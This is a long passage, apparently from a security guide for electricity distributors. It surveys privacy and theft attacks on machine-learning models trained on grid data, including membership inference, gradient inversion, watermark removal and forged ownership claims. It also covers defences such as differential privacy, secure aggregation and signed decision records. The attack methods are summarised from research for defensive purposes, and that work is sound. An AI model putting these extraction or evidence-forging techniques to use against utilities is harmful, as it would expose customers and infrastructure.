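The data behind a model usually travel further than the model itself. In the illustrative distributor, a voltage reading goes from a substation sensor to the historian, then to the business network, a training server and often a supplier. Someone could copy it at any of these places. Training adds another risk because the finished model can reveal something about its training data to people who never had a copy.

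| Where the data are exposed | Who could learn something | What they could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export from the OT network | Anyone with access to the receiving side | Live voltages and switch positions |
| Storage | Insiders; thieves who get a backup | Years of readings for every customer and feeder |
| Training | Anyone who can later query the model | Whether it learned from a particular customer, and facts about that customer |
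| Joint training with other distributors | Whoever runs the central server | The readings used in one training step |
| Live queries to a hosted model | The company that hosts it | The current state of the network |
| The supplier's reuse | The supplier's other customers | Whatever a reused model has retained |

Some of these secrets are about people, such as when a family is away. Others are about equipment, such as when a factory starts its furnaces or which feeder (a line supplying one area) is close to its limit. A method that protects information about people may leave information about equipment unprotected.

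### What the readings show by themselves

A home's total electrical load is the sum of its appliances' loads, and many appliances have a recognisable pattern. A kettle adds two or three kilowatts for a few minutes, while a fridge adds a small load that switches on and off all day. Non-intrusive load monitoring splits the total into the loads of individual appliances, often with a model trained on homes where researchers metered each appliance separately. The result can show when people get up, cook and go out.

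Zhang and Mustafa (2026), in *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, tested a defence that uses a home battery to disguise what the meter records. The battery charges or discharges in the pattern of a real appliance, so the meter may record a washing machine that never ran. They tried it against six monitoring methods that they had not used to design it. The F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell by 79% on one set of homes and 80% on another. In the main tests, the battery's controller did not account for the cost of electricity or battery wear. The defence would also be hard to scale to industry, since disguising a five-megawatt furnace would take a battery of about the same power.

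### Finding out whose data trained a forecaster

A forecasting model usually predicts the data it was trained on slightly better than other data. Membership inference uses this difference to work out whether particular data were in the training set. If a distributor trains a model only on customers who steal electricity, or only on sites with backup generators, membership gives away that sensitive fact, whereas it reveals little if the set includes every customer in the region. Successful membership inference also shows that the model has memorised something, which other attacks may be able to exploit.

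Suppose an attacker has one week of a factory's load and finds that the forecaster predicts it with an error of 5%. That means little by itself, because some weeks are easy to predict. The attacker therefore trains shadow models, which are imitations of the forecaster, half of them with the factory's data and half without. Suppose their errors on this week average 4% with the data and 7% without, with a standard deviation of one percentage point in both groups. If the errors follow bell curves, the likelihood ratio is

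e^(−1²/2) ÷ e^(−2²/2) = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5

An error of 5% is therefore 4.5 times as likely if the forecaster was trained on the factory's data. The attacker can multiply the ratios from several weeks. Ten weeks with a ratio of only 1.5 each give about 58. (This assumes that the weeks are independent. Weeks from one factory resemble each other, so the real evidence is weaker.)

*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) tested several attacks of this kind on hospital brain recordings and on electricity readings from Portugal. In each run, the researchers trained a forecaster on 20 patients or customers and tried to distinguish them from 20 others. Each patient or customer supplied 14,881 overlapping windows, each with 100 past values and 20 values to predict. The forecaster was either an LSTM, an established type of network that reads a sequence step by step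 and keeps a memory of it, or N-HiTS, a newer design that works at several time scales at once. The researchers stopped training early to limit memorisation.

The table shows the best result in each case. The attacker had 64 shadow models and knew the target's architecture and training method.

| Data and target | Single training windows identified, at a 0.1% false positive rate | Patients or customers identified, with no false positives |
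| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain recordings, N-HiTS | 23.3% | 100% |
| Brain recordings, LSTM | 3.8% | 41% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 6.7% | 73% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 4.8% | 38% |

Testing only single windows would badly understate the risk to a customer. But the customer figures are rough, because each run had only 20 outsiders who could cause a false positive, and the electricity results often varied by about 20 percentage points between runs.

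These attackers could train shadow models on data from the same customers they were trying to detect in the training data. When they had only other customers' data, the best electricity results fell from 73% to 13% for N-HiTS and from 38% to 9% for the LSTM. A supplier or insider who already has the readings is therefore much better able than an outsider to find out what a model was trained on.

Johansson and colleagues varied the forecast horizon from 5 to 80 hours and found that longer forecasts generally leaked more about single windows. At the customer level, one attack kept improving as the horizon grew, while the other two were most successful at about 20 hours. Leakage fell as the number of training customers rose from 10 to 20 and then 40. A regional forecaster trained on 100,000 homes should reveal much less about each home, but a model for one industrial estate could be close to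 the tested conditions.

The paper calls its electricity customers households, but on any reading of its units, it includes only those with an average load of at least 50 kilowatts. A typical European home averages less than one kilowatt, so the results probably apply more to offices and factories than to homes.

### Inferring traits and missing peaks

An attacker may also try to infer a fact that appears nowhere in the readings, such as whether a customer lives alone. Researchers call this property inference. *A Blackbox Model Is All You Need to Breach Privacy* (Aly, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2023) tested it on forecasting models that were each trained on a single Irish household, using data from 4,233 households.

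The attacker first trains similar forecasters for households whose traits are known. The attacker gives each forecaster random numbers, then feeds its forecast back in as the next input many times. The final output is the model's signature, and a classifier learns which signatures go with which traits. The attacker can then get the signature of a new household's forecaster through its query interface.

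The researchers measured how often the classifier would rank a random household with the trait above a random one without it. Guessing gives 50%. Over eight traits, the attack averaged 71.4%, compared with 77.1% for a classifier that had the actual readings. Query access gave about four-fifths of the improvement over guessing that the readings did. For living alone, the scores were 81.0% and 86.1%. The 1% difference that the paper highlights applies only to owning a desktop computer, which was hard to detect even from the readings.

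A regional forecaster combines data from many thousands of households, so this method would not reveal whether a particular household has only one occupant. A forecaster trained on data from a single factory would be as exposed as the Irish forecasters.

Utilities also use imputation models, which fill gaps in records caused by failed sensors or lost connections. Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026) attacked several of these models in *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*. Their attacker removes one day from a month of readings, asks the target model to fill it in, and compares the error with that of a reference model trained on other data. If the target model's error is much smaller, that model was probably trained on that month.

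On the same scale, where guessing gives 50%, the attack scored 65% to 77% against models trained from scratch and 85% to 90% against models first trained on public data and then fine-tuned on private data. The attacker had the public starting weights in the tests on fine-tuned models. This is realistic for a utility, since a supplier may well adapt one general model to each customer.

Taleb and colleagues then used the models to locate consumption peaks in 12-hour gaps. Roughly 75% to 80% of the models' estimated peak times were correct to within an hour, compared with 40% to 45% for identical models trained on other households. They ran this test only on households where the membership attack had already worked, so the figures describe the most exposed customers. Someone with part of a factory's record might use such a model to estimate when the missing peaks occurred.

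### What joint training exposes

Several distributors can use federated learning to train one forecaster together without pooling their customers' readings. A central server sends the current model to every participant. Each participant calculates how the error on its own data would change with each weight, and returns only these numbers, called the gradient. The server averages the gradients, updates the model and starts again.

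Gradient inversion reconstructs the readings from the gradient. Suppose the model is

forecast = wx + b

Here x is yesterday's load of 300 megawatts, w is 1 and b is 10, so the forecast, wx + b, is 310. Today's load turns out to be 320. If training minimises the squared error, the gradient for b is 2 × (310 − 320) = −20, and the gradient for w is that number times x, or −6,000. Whoever runs the server can divide −6,000 by −20 to get yesterday's load. They also know w and b, so they can calculate the forecast and then use the gradient for b to work out today's load.

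Averaging several examples makes this harder. If a second example has a load of 400 and a forecast 5 megawatts too high, the average gradients are −5 and −1,000. Dividing the second by the first gives 200, which matches neither load.

For larger networks, attackers usually start with invented readings, calculate the gradient these would produce, and adjust the readings until that gradient matches the real one. Methods designed for pictures work poorly on load data. They often favour answers in which neighbouring values are similar, but a load can jump when a machine starts. Attackers can also often calculate a picture's label directly, whereas a forecaster's training example includes a whole series of future values.

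*TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that recovers readings from the gradients of forecasting models. It favours reconstructions that repeat regularly and follow a steady trend, and uses a second model, trained on similar data, to set plausible limits for them. With one example per gradient, the attack recovered London smart-meter readings almost exactly from two simple networks, with errors below 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 2. The error was about 0.19 for a more elaborate temporal convolutional network, and the lowest error for that network with four examples per gradient was 0.47. The attack recovered only the general trend from a network made entirely of gated recurrent units, which discard some of the information they receive.

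Adding noise to the gradients raised the attack's error on a simple network from almost zero to 0.59. An older attack, which trains on gradients with the same noise, still had an error of only 0.22. Removing part of the gradient gave hardly any protection.

Large batches protect data less than they once seemed to. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128 without tampering with the model. The attacker looks for a ReLU neuron that only one example switches on and divides that neuron's gradients, as above, to recover the example exactly. The attacker then works out the example's label and subtracts the example's contribution from the whole gradient. This often leaves another neuron with only one example, so the process can be repeated.

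Recovery dropped to 17.5% for batches of 256 photographs. It was 47.5% for batches of 128 sets of smartphone motion measurements, which are closer to sensor data. An attacker who had some similar data and could alter the model before sending it out recovered every example in batches of 512 motion measurements.

Much of this attack doesn't carry over directly to forecasting. It needs a classifier, because it finds each label by trying every class, while a forecaster's target can be any number. It also needs a fully connected first layer with ReLU, and participants who send their gradient after a single training step. Overlapping windows of load data would probably activate almost the same neurons, leaving fewer neurons that only one example activates. But the division works for a forecaster with a suitable first layer, so someone may well adapt the attack. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also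 found that the least typical examples were recovered first. In a distributor's data, these might be storms and plant shutdowns.

### Sending less data and controlling its use

The simplest remedy is for the distributor to send less data. If the load forecaster needs only hourly totals for each feeder, the distributor can add up the individual readings inside its own network and export only the totals. Nobody could detect one household's kettle use in the hourly total for 400 homes. Removing customers' names is much less effective, because someone who knows which week a factory closed for repairs may be able to find its record among hundreds. The distributor should also remove equipment labels that the model doesn't need, since a saboteur could use them for many years.

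A data diode makes the transfer one-way by having a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so nobody outside can send a command back through it. This fits the agencies' advice to push selected data out of the OT network. The diode protects the equipment from intruders but does not keep the exported data secret, because the data is as readable at the other end as it was before. The sender gets no confirmation that its messages arrived, so it has to number them and perhaps repeat them. Updated models need a separate, controlled way in. The voltage recommender could send training data out through a diode, but the live model has to stay inside because its set-points must reach the equipment.

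Once a supplier has the data, the distributor depends mostly on the contract to protect it. The contract should state what the supplier may use the data for, and whether that includes training models for other customers. It should also apply to subcontractors and to live queries, because a supplier might otherwise store those queries and train on them later.

The distributor should require the supplier to delete any model fine-tuned on the readings as well as the readings themselves, because some of the peaks may still be recoverable from the model. It should also ask whether the model's starting weights are public. A breach of the deletion terms would be hard to notice, so withholding data the supplier doesn't need is safer than relying on a contract.

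### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect a result. Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, use the standard definition. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the procedure that produces the result, including its random noise. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. When δ is zero, including the record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely if ε is 0.1, 2.7 times if ε is 1, and 148 times if ε is 5.

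Suppose the distributor wants to publish the total load of 400 homes, which is 200 kilowatts. It counts each home at no more than 10 kilowatts, so adding or removing one home changes the total by at most 10. It then adds Laplace noise with an average size of 10 ÷ ε kilowatts. With an ε of 1, the published total is off by 10 kilowatts on average, or 5%. However, each additional publication weakens the privacy protection. To publish 24 hourly totals with an ε of 1 for the whole day, the simplest method gives each hour an ε of 1/24. The noise then averages 240 kilowatts, which is more than the load.

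During training, the program limits the size of each example's gradient, adds noise to the sum, and tracks the total ε over all the steps. Johansson and colleagues tried this with N-HiTS on the electricity data. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the strongest noise reduced the share of training windows an attack identified from 7.1% to 3.3%, but raised the average forecasting error by 19%. They report the amount of noise but not ε. With an ε of 1 for each customer, no attack could have identified more than about 0.27% at that false positive rate, so the customers' actual guarantee must have been much weaker.

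A supplier may also define a record in a way that makes its product look more private. If a record is one window and each customer supplies 14,881 windows, the guaranteed ε for a customer can be up to 14,881 times the ε for a window, so a buyer should ask for the ε per customer.

The loss of accuracy varies a lot between models. On a dataset of household appliance loads, Trieu and colleagues found that increasing the noise from their lightest to their heaviest level reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, a fairly large network, by 21% to 22%. Two smaller networks lost no more than 3%.

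### Computing on hidden data

Secure aggregation hides each participant's gradient from the server during joint training. Suppose three distributors want to send the numbers 4, 6 and 11. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its own number and the other subtracts. If the secret numbers are 50, 20 and 70, the distributors might send 74, 26 and −79. The server learns nothing useful from any one of these, but they add up to 21, the correct total.

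The total can still leak information. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation alone doesn't stop membership inference, so engineers typically combine it with differential privacy. Secure aggregation also needs enough participants. If there are only two, each can subtract its own number from the total and find the other's.

Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption can protect live queries. In multiparty computation, several machines hold random-looking shares of the readings and calculate the answer together, without any machine seeing the readings. The protection fails if the machines' owners pool their shares, so one supplier shouldn't run them all. With homomorphic encryption, the supplier's server calculates directly on encrypted readings and returns an encrypted answer that only the distributor can decrypt.

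Trieu and colleagues measured the overhead of both on small computers and then simulated a larger system. The table gives their figures for AlexNet classifying heartbeats, with 70 people using the system at once.

| | Average response time | Energy per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differential privacy in training | 0.185 seconds | 0.0011 watt-hours |
| Multiparty computation, three machines | 76.8 seconds | 0.50 watt-hours |
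| Homomorphic encryption | 3,102 seconds | 20.0 watt-hours |

Differential privacy looks far better here, but it protects only the training data and still lets the server see every live reading.

Most of the delay in the other two cases was spent waiting in a queue. Without the queue, multiparty computation took about 21 seconds and homomorphic encryption about 11 minutes. With a model of this size, homomorphic encryption is therefore too slow for the voltage recommender, which decides once a minute, but it could still work for an hourly load forecast. Smaller models are much faster. With LeNet-5 and two machines, multiparty computation took 0.7 to 1.2 seconds, depending on the number of users.

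Neither technique makes it harder to copy the model through queries. As Trieu and colleagues point out, the caller still receives an ordinary answer and can train a surrogate on it. Homomorphic encryption may help a thief, because the supplier can't inspect encrypted queries for signs of extraction, although query caps still work. If the model is trained with differential privacy, a thief needs more queries to make an equally good copy, but the original is also less accurate.

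### Why household privacy doesn't protect the plant

Differential privacy for households is designed to preserve the patterns that many households share, because a forecaster needs them. A saboteur may want the same patterns, such as the hour when a feeder comes closest to its limit.

A large customer on the same feeder is also difficult to hide. Suppose a factory that draws 2,000 kilowatts joins the 400 homes in the example. If the distributor counts it at no more than 10 kilowatts, the published total is far too low. If it raises the limit to 2,000 kilowatts, the noise also averages 2,000 kilowatts and hides the homes' load. The distributor would do better to leave the factory out of the total and decide separately who may see its load.

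Other secrets are about the system rather than any customer, for example that a certain switch always stays open in winter. This pattern appears in thousands of records, and removing one of them changes almost nothing, so a guarantee that protects single records does not hide it.

To protect secrets like these, the distributor has to control who can use the model as well as who can read the data. Before sharing a model, the distributor can test it by training a second version on data altered so that, for example, the factory's furnaces start two hours later. If someone who can only query the two versions can tell which was trained on the real starting time, the distributor should restrict access to the model as tightly as access to the historian.

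## Proving that a suspect model was stolen

Suppose a software company starts selling a load forecaster that makes the same odd mistakes as the example distributor's. To win a claim, the distributor has to show that the company's model derives from the distributor's and wasn't built independently, and that whoever copied the original had no right to.

Comparing the two models' answers can help show whether the suspect model was derived from the other or built independently, but not whether the owner permitted any copying. If the same supplier lawfully sold both companies versions of one base model, the two forecasting models would agree closely without any theft. The evidence on permission is in contracts, account terms and access logs.

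The distributor also has to be able to query the suspect model. A thief who sells forecasts must let customers use the copy, but a saboteur who keeps a stolen intrusion detector on a laptop never has to give anyone else access to it. The tests below are therefore mostly useful against commercial theft.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and dataset inference

A watermark is a set of secret, unusual answers that the owner trains into a model. The owner picks some inputs, called triggers, assigns each a wrong answer, and adds these pairs to the training data. The finished model gives those answers, while an unrelated model almost never does. For example, the owner might train the forecaster to predict a load of exactly 140 megawatts for a 31-degree January night after a day with a load of 83 megawatts.

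Watermarks are deliberate mistakes, so using them in infrastructure requires care. The distributor should never train its intrusion detector to output "no alarm" in response to a trigger, since anyone who learned the trigger could use it to hide an attack. The distributor should probably not watermark the voltage recommender, because a wrong set-point could reach real equipment.

Fingerprinting identifies a finished model without changing it. The owner searches for inputs on which the model behaves unlike other models, often by altering ordinary inputs slightly until it misclassifies them. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, found that a much simpler method did about as well on image classifiers. In that method, the owner collects inputs that the original model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect makes the same mistakes.

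Suppose the original and an independent model each classify 95% of inputs correctly and disagree on 8%. They agree on the other 92%, so a suspect model matching the original on a random input is weak evidence of theft. The independent model is wrong on only 5% of inputs, so the original is right in disagreements on at most 5% of inputs. In the remaining disagreements, on at least 3% of inputs, the original is wrong. Since the original is wrong on only 5% of inputs, the two models disagree on at least 60% of its mistakes.

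Most fingerprints work only on classifiers. In *LiteGuard*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe one that also works on models that output numbers, such as load forecasters. They gather known copies of the protected model and independently trained models, including snapshots saved during training. They then adjust an input and a small scoring rule together until the rule scores the copies' outputs near 1 and the independent models' outputs near 0. A suspect model's result is its average score over many such inputs. On networks trained on weather data, a random pirated copy outscored a random independent model 97.1% of the time. For models predicting the properties of molecules, the figure was 80.3%. A high score is a good reason to investigate, but it should not decide a lawsuit on its own, because an independently trained model can also score high.

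Dataset inference tests whether the suspect model learned from the owner's data. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works for classifiers, which tend to place their training examples further from the decision boundary than other examples. The owner measures these distances in the original model for both private training examples and public examples, then trains a small model to tell the two groups apart. If that model also finds a clear difference between the groups using distances measured in the suspect, the suspect probably learned from the private examples, either directly or by copying the original.

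This test would suit a case in which someone stole the historian and trained a new model on it, but it can also wrongly flag an independent model trained on similar data. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, an independent model scored as high as 90% on the test's scale, while a genuine copy scored as low as 72.8%. Neighbouring distributors have the same weather and holidays, so their load data may well be similar enough to cause a false match.

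### Calculating the chance of a coincidence

Suppose the distributor sends 20 secret triggers to the suspect, which gives the expected answer to 18. Assume that an unrelated model would match each trigger with probability 0.1. The chance that it would match at least 18 is

190 × 0.1¹⁸ × 0.9² + 20 × 0.1¹⁹ × 0.9 + 0.1²⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶

The three terms are the chances of matching exactly 18, 19 and 20 triggers. There are 190 ways to choose which 18 match and 20 ways to choose which 19 match. The total is about 1 in 6.4 quadrillion.

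The calculation assumes that the matches are independent, meaning that an unrelated model that matches one trigger is no more likely to match the next. Triggers are often variations on one idea, which breaks this assumption. Suppose the 20 triggers are four groups of five near-copies, and an unrelated model matches either all or none of each group. To match at least 18 triggers, it only has to match all four groups, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

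The result is the probability that an *unrelated* model would do as well as the suspect, not the probability that the suspect is innocent. A model that lawfully shares a supplier's base model isn't unrelated, so this probability doesn't apply to it.

The owner has to measure the 0.1. Godinot and colleagues point out that fingerprints have no theoretical guarantee against false alarms, so the owner needs a pool of unrelated models for comparison. If ten unrelated forecasters all fall short of 18 matches, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is much stronger if those ten match between zero and three triggers each than if they each match 15.

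### What survives extraction and tampering

A thief who trains a surrogate on the original's answers may never copy the watermark, because ordinary queries rarely resemble the triggers. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on image classifiers. Every watermarked original matched all its triggers, and models without the watermark matched at most 3% on average. The table shows the average share of triggers that stolen copies matched. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

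| Watermark | CIFAR-10, copied from probabilities | CIFAR-10, copied from labels | CIFAR-100, copied from probabilities | CIFAR-100, copied from labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | 1.2% | 0% | 34.7% | 0% |
| EWE | 15.0% | 0.6% | 50.8% | 3.6% |
| SSW, trained from scratch | 89.6% | 72.4% | 92.7% | 34.8% |
| T2S | 99.9% | 97.6% | 95.4% | 68.7% |

Content is an early method whose triggers have little to do with the model's normal task. EWE makes the model process triggers much as it processes ordinary inputs, so that a copy is more likely to learn both. SSW and T2S both simulate the theft in advance. In T2S, the owner trains a simulated copy alongside the original, checks how well the copy reproduces the watermark, and adjusts the original so that later copies reproduce it better.

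A watermark that only partly survives can still be strong evidence. A copy that keeps 68.7% of its triggers would match about 14 of 20. Under the same assumptions, an unrelated model would have about a 1 in 4.6 billion chance of matching at least 14.

Pruning, which sets small weights to zero, did little to remove the T2S watermark from stolen copies. They still matched more than 90% of triggers until the thief had pruned over 70% of the weights, and by then the copies were much less accurate. Training a copy on the correct labels as well as the original's answers weakened the watermark more. When Mei and colleagues trained a smaller model this way, it matched 73.9% of triggers on CIFAR-10 and 80.7% on CIFAR-100. A thief copying a load forecaster could easily do the same wherever the actual load is published, since the figures come out within days of each forecast.

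Fine-tuning weakens some newer watermarks only modestly. *DeepTracer* (2025) reports that a clothing classifier retrained to recognise handwritten digits still matched 80% to 87% of its triggers.

A thief who sets out to remove a watermark can damage it far more. The attack in *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) exploits the fact that many triggers are ordinary inputs with a pattern added, so the decision boundary must run between the two. It fine-tunes the copy on heavily altered ordinary inputs with random labels, together with a small amount of normal data, and pushes the final layer's weights away from their old values. Against EWE, this cut the share of matching triggers by 91.25% and reduced accuracy by only 0.54%. The paper's own watermark instead teaches the model an extra class made of unrelated inputs, and extracted copies still matched at least 70.15% of its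 triggers after the attack.

Fingerprints have similar weaknesses. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) warns that a thief can combine pruning with fine-tuning, or train the copy on adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that many fingerprints use. A thief can also watch for the test queries. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes successful attacks on language-model fingerprints and recommends test queries that look like ordinary ones. The impossible January night above does not follow that advice, and any sensible forecasting service might reject it.

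### How a false accuser makes evidence

A dishonest owner can choose triggers that also produce the expected answers from models that were not stolen. In an attack described by Liu and colleagues, the false accuser trains several models for the same task as the intended victim's model, then alters ordinary inputs until all of them give the same wrong answer. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so a competitor's model will often give that answer too.

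On CIFAR-10, an innocent model with a different architecture and different training data matched 94.3% of such triggers. With honest triggers for one common watermark, the best-matching independent model matched only 10%. At a 94.3% match rate, an innocent model would match at least 18 of 20 triggers about nine times in ten, yet the calculation above would still give a probability of 1 in 6.4 quadrillion. Making the triggers took less than 15 minutes, excluding model training. Liu and colleagues also tested Amazon's Rekognition face-analysis service, which matched 68.4% of their triggers. The strictest threshold for any of the watermarks or fingerprints in that test was 59%. *FIT-Print* (2025) found that even a basic method of altering inputs can produce false claims against fingerprints.

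Registering a commitment in advance prevents the easiest version of this fraud, in which an accuser waits for a competitor's model to appear and then makes triggers that fit it. Before releasing the model, the owner computes a hash of the model, the triggers and the expected answers, and gets a timestamp that outsiders can check. An accuser can still register triggers designed to fool most future models, which is how the attack on Rekognition worked.

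A court's expert can catch many of these by running the triggers on independent models that the accuser has never seen. If those models match too, the suspect's match is not evidence of theft. The expert could also choose the triggers, but for a watermark they must do so before the owner trains it into the model. Liu and colleagues assume that the accuser has data similar to the victim's, so keeping operational data private offers some protection, though not against a utility's own supplier and perhaps not against a neighbouring utility.

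### American Superconductor and Sinovel

The best-documented theft of this kind in the energy industry involved conventional software, not a machine-learning model. American Superconductor (AMSC), a US company, sold software that controls the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid to Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker. Part of the system keeps a turbine running when the flow of electricity in the grid briefly dips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin with Theft* (2013). The indictment alleged that by March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million and had agreed to buy over $700 million more.

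Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who led automation engineering at an AMSC subsidiary in Klagenfurt, Austria. On March 7, 2011, he secretly downloaded the source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. Three months later, AMSC's field workers in China found unauthorised versions of the software on Sinovel turbines, as Fox Business' *Federal judge fines Chinese wind turbine maker* reported. Sinovel also put software compiled from the stolen code into several turbines in Massachusetts, and the companies that built those turbines helped investigators. Emails and Skype messages tied Karabasevic to the download.

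A jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018, almost seven years after the theft. AMSC had lost almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce, according to the department's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*. The court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million. The department's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group* reported that Sinovel settled with AMSC for $57.5 million, in addition to a $1.5 million fine.

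Query limits and watermarks would not have stopped Karabasevic, who worked for the company and could access the code from his office. The prosecution could use a dated download, private messages and software found in installed machines, so it didn't have to rely on statistics about how the turbines behaved. An owner whose model file is found unchanged in someone else's equipment also has direct evidence, because the hashes match. If the thief has altered the file or trained a surrogate, the hashes differ, and logs and messages matter even more.

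### What to do after a theft

If the illustrative distributor suspects a theft, it should respond in roughly this order.

1. Preserve the access logs. Staff should copy records of queries, downloads and building entry to storage that a suspected insider can't reach, before automatic deletion removes them.
2. Test the suspect copy. The distributor should use an ordinary customer account, mix triggers with normal queries, and keep some triggers back for a court's expert. Once the suspect has seen a trigger, it can train the copy to answer differently.
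3. Revoke keys and accounts. If the thief may still have access, this comes straight after copying the logs, without waiting for the test. Revocation stops further copying but does nothing to a model that the thief has already decrypted.
4. Assume that attackers can rehearse offline. Until the distributor replaces the stolen detector, the absence of alarms is weak evidence that nobody is inside the network, and fixed rules and human checks have to do more of the work.
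5. Retrain the model or change its thresholds where that helps. Lowering the detector's alarm threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 would catch a disguise that scores 0.79, but not one that scores 0.40, and it would add false alarms. Retraining on similar data may not help much either, because disguises can transfer between models just as a false accuser's triggers do. The distributor should therefore prepare disguises on the stolen version and try them on the new one. If they still work, it should change which traffic measurements the detector uses.

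## Deciding what a decision record must prove

Suppose the illustrative distributor raises the voltage set-point at one of its substations from 11.0 to 11.4 kilovolts at 18:42 on 12 January. Refrigeration motors at a nearby cold store burn out that evening, and the owner wants compensation. The supplier insists its voltage recommender never recommended 11.4. A change that large needs a person's approval, and the distributor's operations manager insists nobody gave it. The log contains an approval from an engineer's account, but the engineer says someone else was using the account.

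All three could be telling the truth. An intruder with the engineer's password could have typed in 11.4 while the model was recommending 11.0. To find out, an investigator has to establish several separate facts:

- which readings the recommender received, and which sensors sent them
- which version of the model was running, and with which settings
- which set-point it recommended
- whether anyone approved that exact set-point, and what their screen displayed
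- who could use the engineer's account at 18:42
- which command reached the substation, and which machine sent it
- what the voltage did afterwards

Electrical engineers would have to determine separately whether 11.4 kilovolts ruined the motors. Most of these facts disappear within minutes unless a system stores them. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (1997) state in their framework for non-repudiation that nobody can resolve a dispute unless someone has already recorded the evidence.

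### Eight kinds of denial

In the general part of standard 13888, ISO/IEC (2020) define eight kinds of non-repudiation. The table applies them to the dispute.

| Kind | What the evidence has to show | In the dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creation | A party created the content | The recommender produced the figure 11.4 |
| Sending | A party sent the message | The recommender sent a message to the control room |
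| Origin | A party created the content and sent it | The recommender produced 11.4 and sent it |
| Receipt | The recipient got a message | The substation controller got a command |
| Delivery | The recipient got the message and its content | The controller got a command for 11.4 |
| Knowledge | The recipient took notice of the content | The engineer read "11.4" |
| Submission | A delivery service accepted the message | The telecoms network accepted the command |
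| Transport | A delivery service delivered the message to the intended recipient | The telecoms network delivered it to the right substation |

An approval is also a message, so the distributor needs evidence of its origin too. The hardest thing to prove is that the engineer knew what a message said. Part 3 of the standard, which sets out methods using digital signatures, covers only origin, delivery, submission and transport (ISO/IEC, 2020). The distributor could get some evidence of knowledge by making the engineer type the new set-point instead of clicking a button.

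In 1997 the two bodies described the goal as "irrefutable evidence", but the 2020 text of the standard drops the word "irrefutable". It adds that evidence doesn't necessarily prove that something is true, and it leaves settling disputes to others. Part 3 also requires whoever produces the evidence to know in advance which kinds the other side will accept. The distributor and its supplier should therefore agree on signatures and time sources in the purchase contract, because agreement will be harder to reach after an accident.

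Some old substation controllers can't make digital signatures. In such cases, ISO/IEC allows a trusted third party to make and check the evidence with a secret key that only it holds, so neither the distributor nor the supplier can forge the evidence.

IEC 62443-3-3, a widely used security standard for industrial control systems, requires less than is needed to settle the dispute at all but the highest of its four security levels. The levels range from protection against casual misuse at level 1 to protection against well-funded attackers at level 4. Levels 1 and 2 don't require non-repudiation. At level 3, the system must be able to determine whether a particular person took a particular action, such as changing a configuration or approving information. Only level 4 extends this to software and devices. A level 3 system therefore has to identify the engineer but not the recommender, so the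 distributor should ask for the level 4 non-repudiation requirement even if it buys level 3 for everything else.

A system may also meet the requirement without a signature. According to CIP (2025), the Civil Infrastructure Platform, an industrial version of Linux, meets the matching requirement for components by logging the user's ID, the process ID, the time and the action. Developers who build on the platform have to log what people do in their own applications and protect the logs from alteration. A draft European amendment, IEC (2026), would modify the component requirement, so a buyer should check which edition a supplier's certificate refers to.

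### What a signing key can't prove

A valid signature proves that someone used a key, not that the key's owner made the decision or that the decision was good. It also doesn't determine who pays for the cold store's motors, which depends on contracts and the law.

Control rooms often share accounts because nobody should have to log in before dealing with an emergency, and IEC 62443-3-3 warns against letting authentication hinder emergency actions. But if four people share an account, its log entries can't show which of them acted. The distributor can keep the shared login for viewing and urgent actions, and require a personal smart card and PIN to approve the recommender's larger changes.

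The card also makes the key harder to steal. A thief can copy a key stored as a file on the engineer's laptop unnoticed and sign from anywhere. If the key never leaves the card, the thief has to take the card and learn the PIN, and the engineer will probably notice that the card is missing.

An intruder who controls the engineer's workstation can get the wrong figure signed without stealing anything. The workstation can display 11.1 and send 11.4 to the card, and the engineer will enter the PIN in good faith. A card reader that shows the figure about to be signed on its own small screen prevents most attacks of this kind.

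Some organisations sign records on their employees' behalf. Recommendation X.1159 from ITU-T, the United Nations' telecommunications standards body, describes a system in which a central authority generates the evidence instead of the user. Engineers then don't need a signing card that they could lose. But the signature shows only that the central authority acted, and the link to the engineer depends on how well the authority checked who was making the request.

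Revocation helps once someone notices a theft, but it doesn't stop the thief from backdating a signature. Suppose the engineer reports the card missing at 20:10, and the distributor revokes its certificate (the signed statement that links the public key to the engineer) at 20:25. The thief can still make a signature at 21:00 and write 18:42 in it. ISO/IEC therefore keep the times of the event and the evidence in separate fields. They also require an outside service to confirm that the signature existed, or that someone had recorded it, by a certain time.

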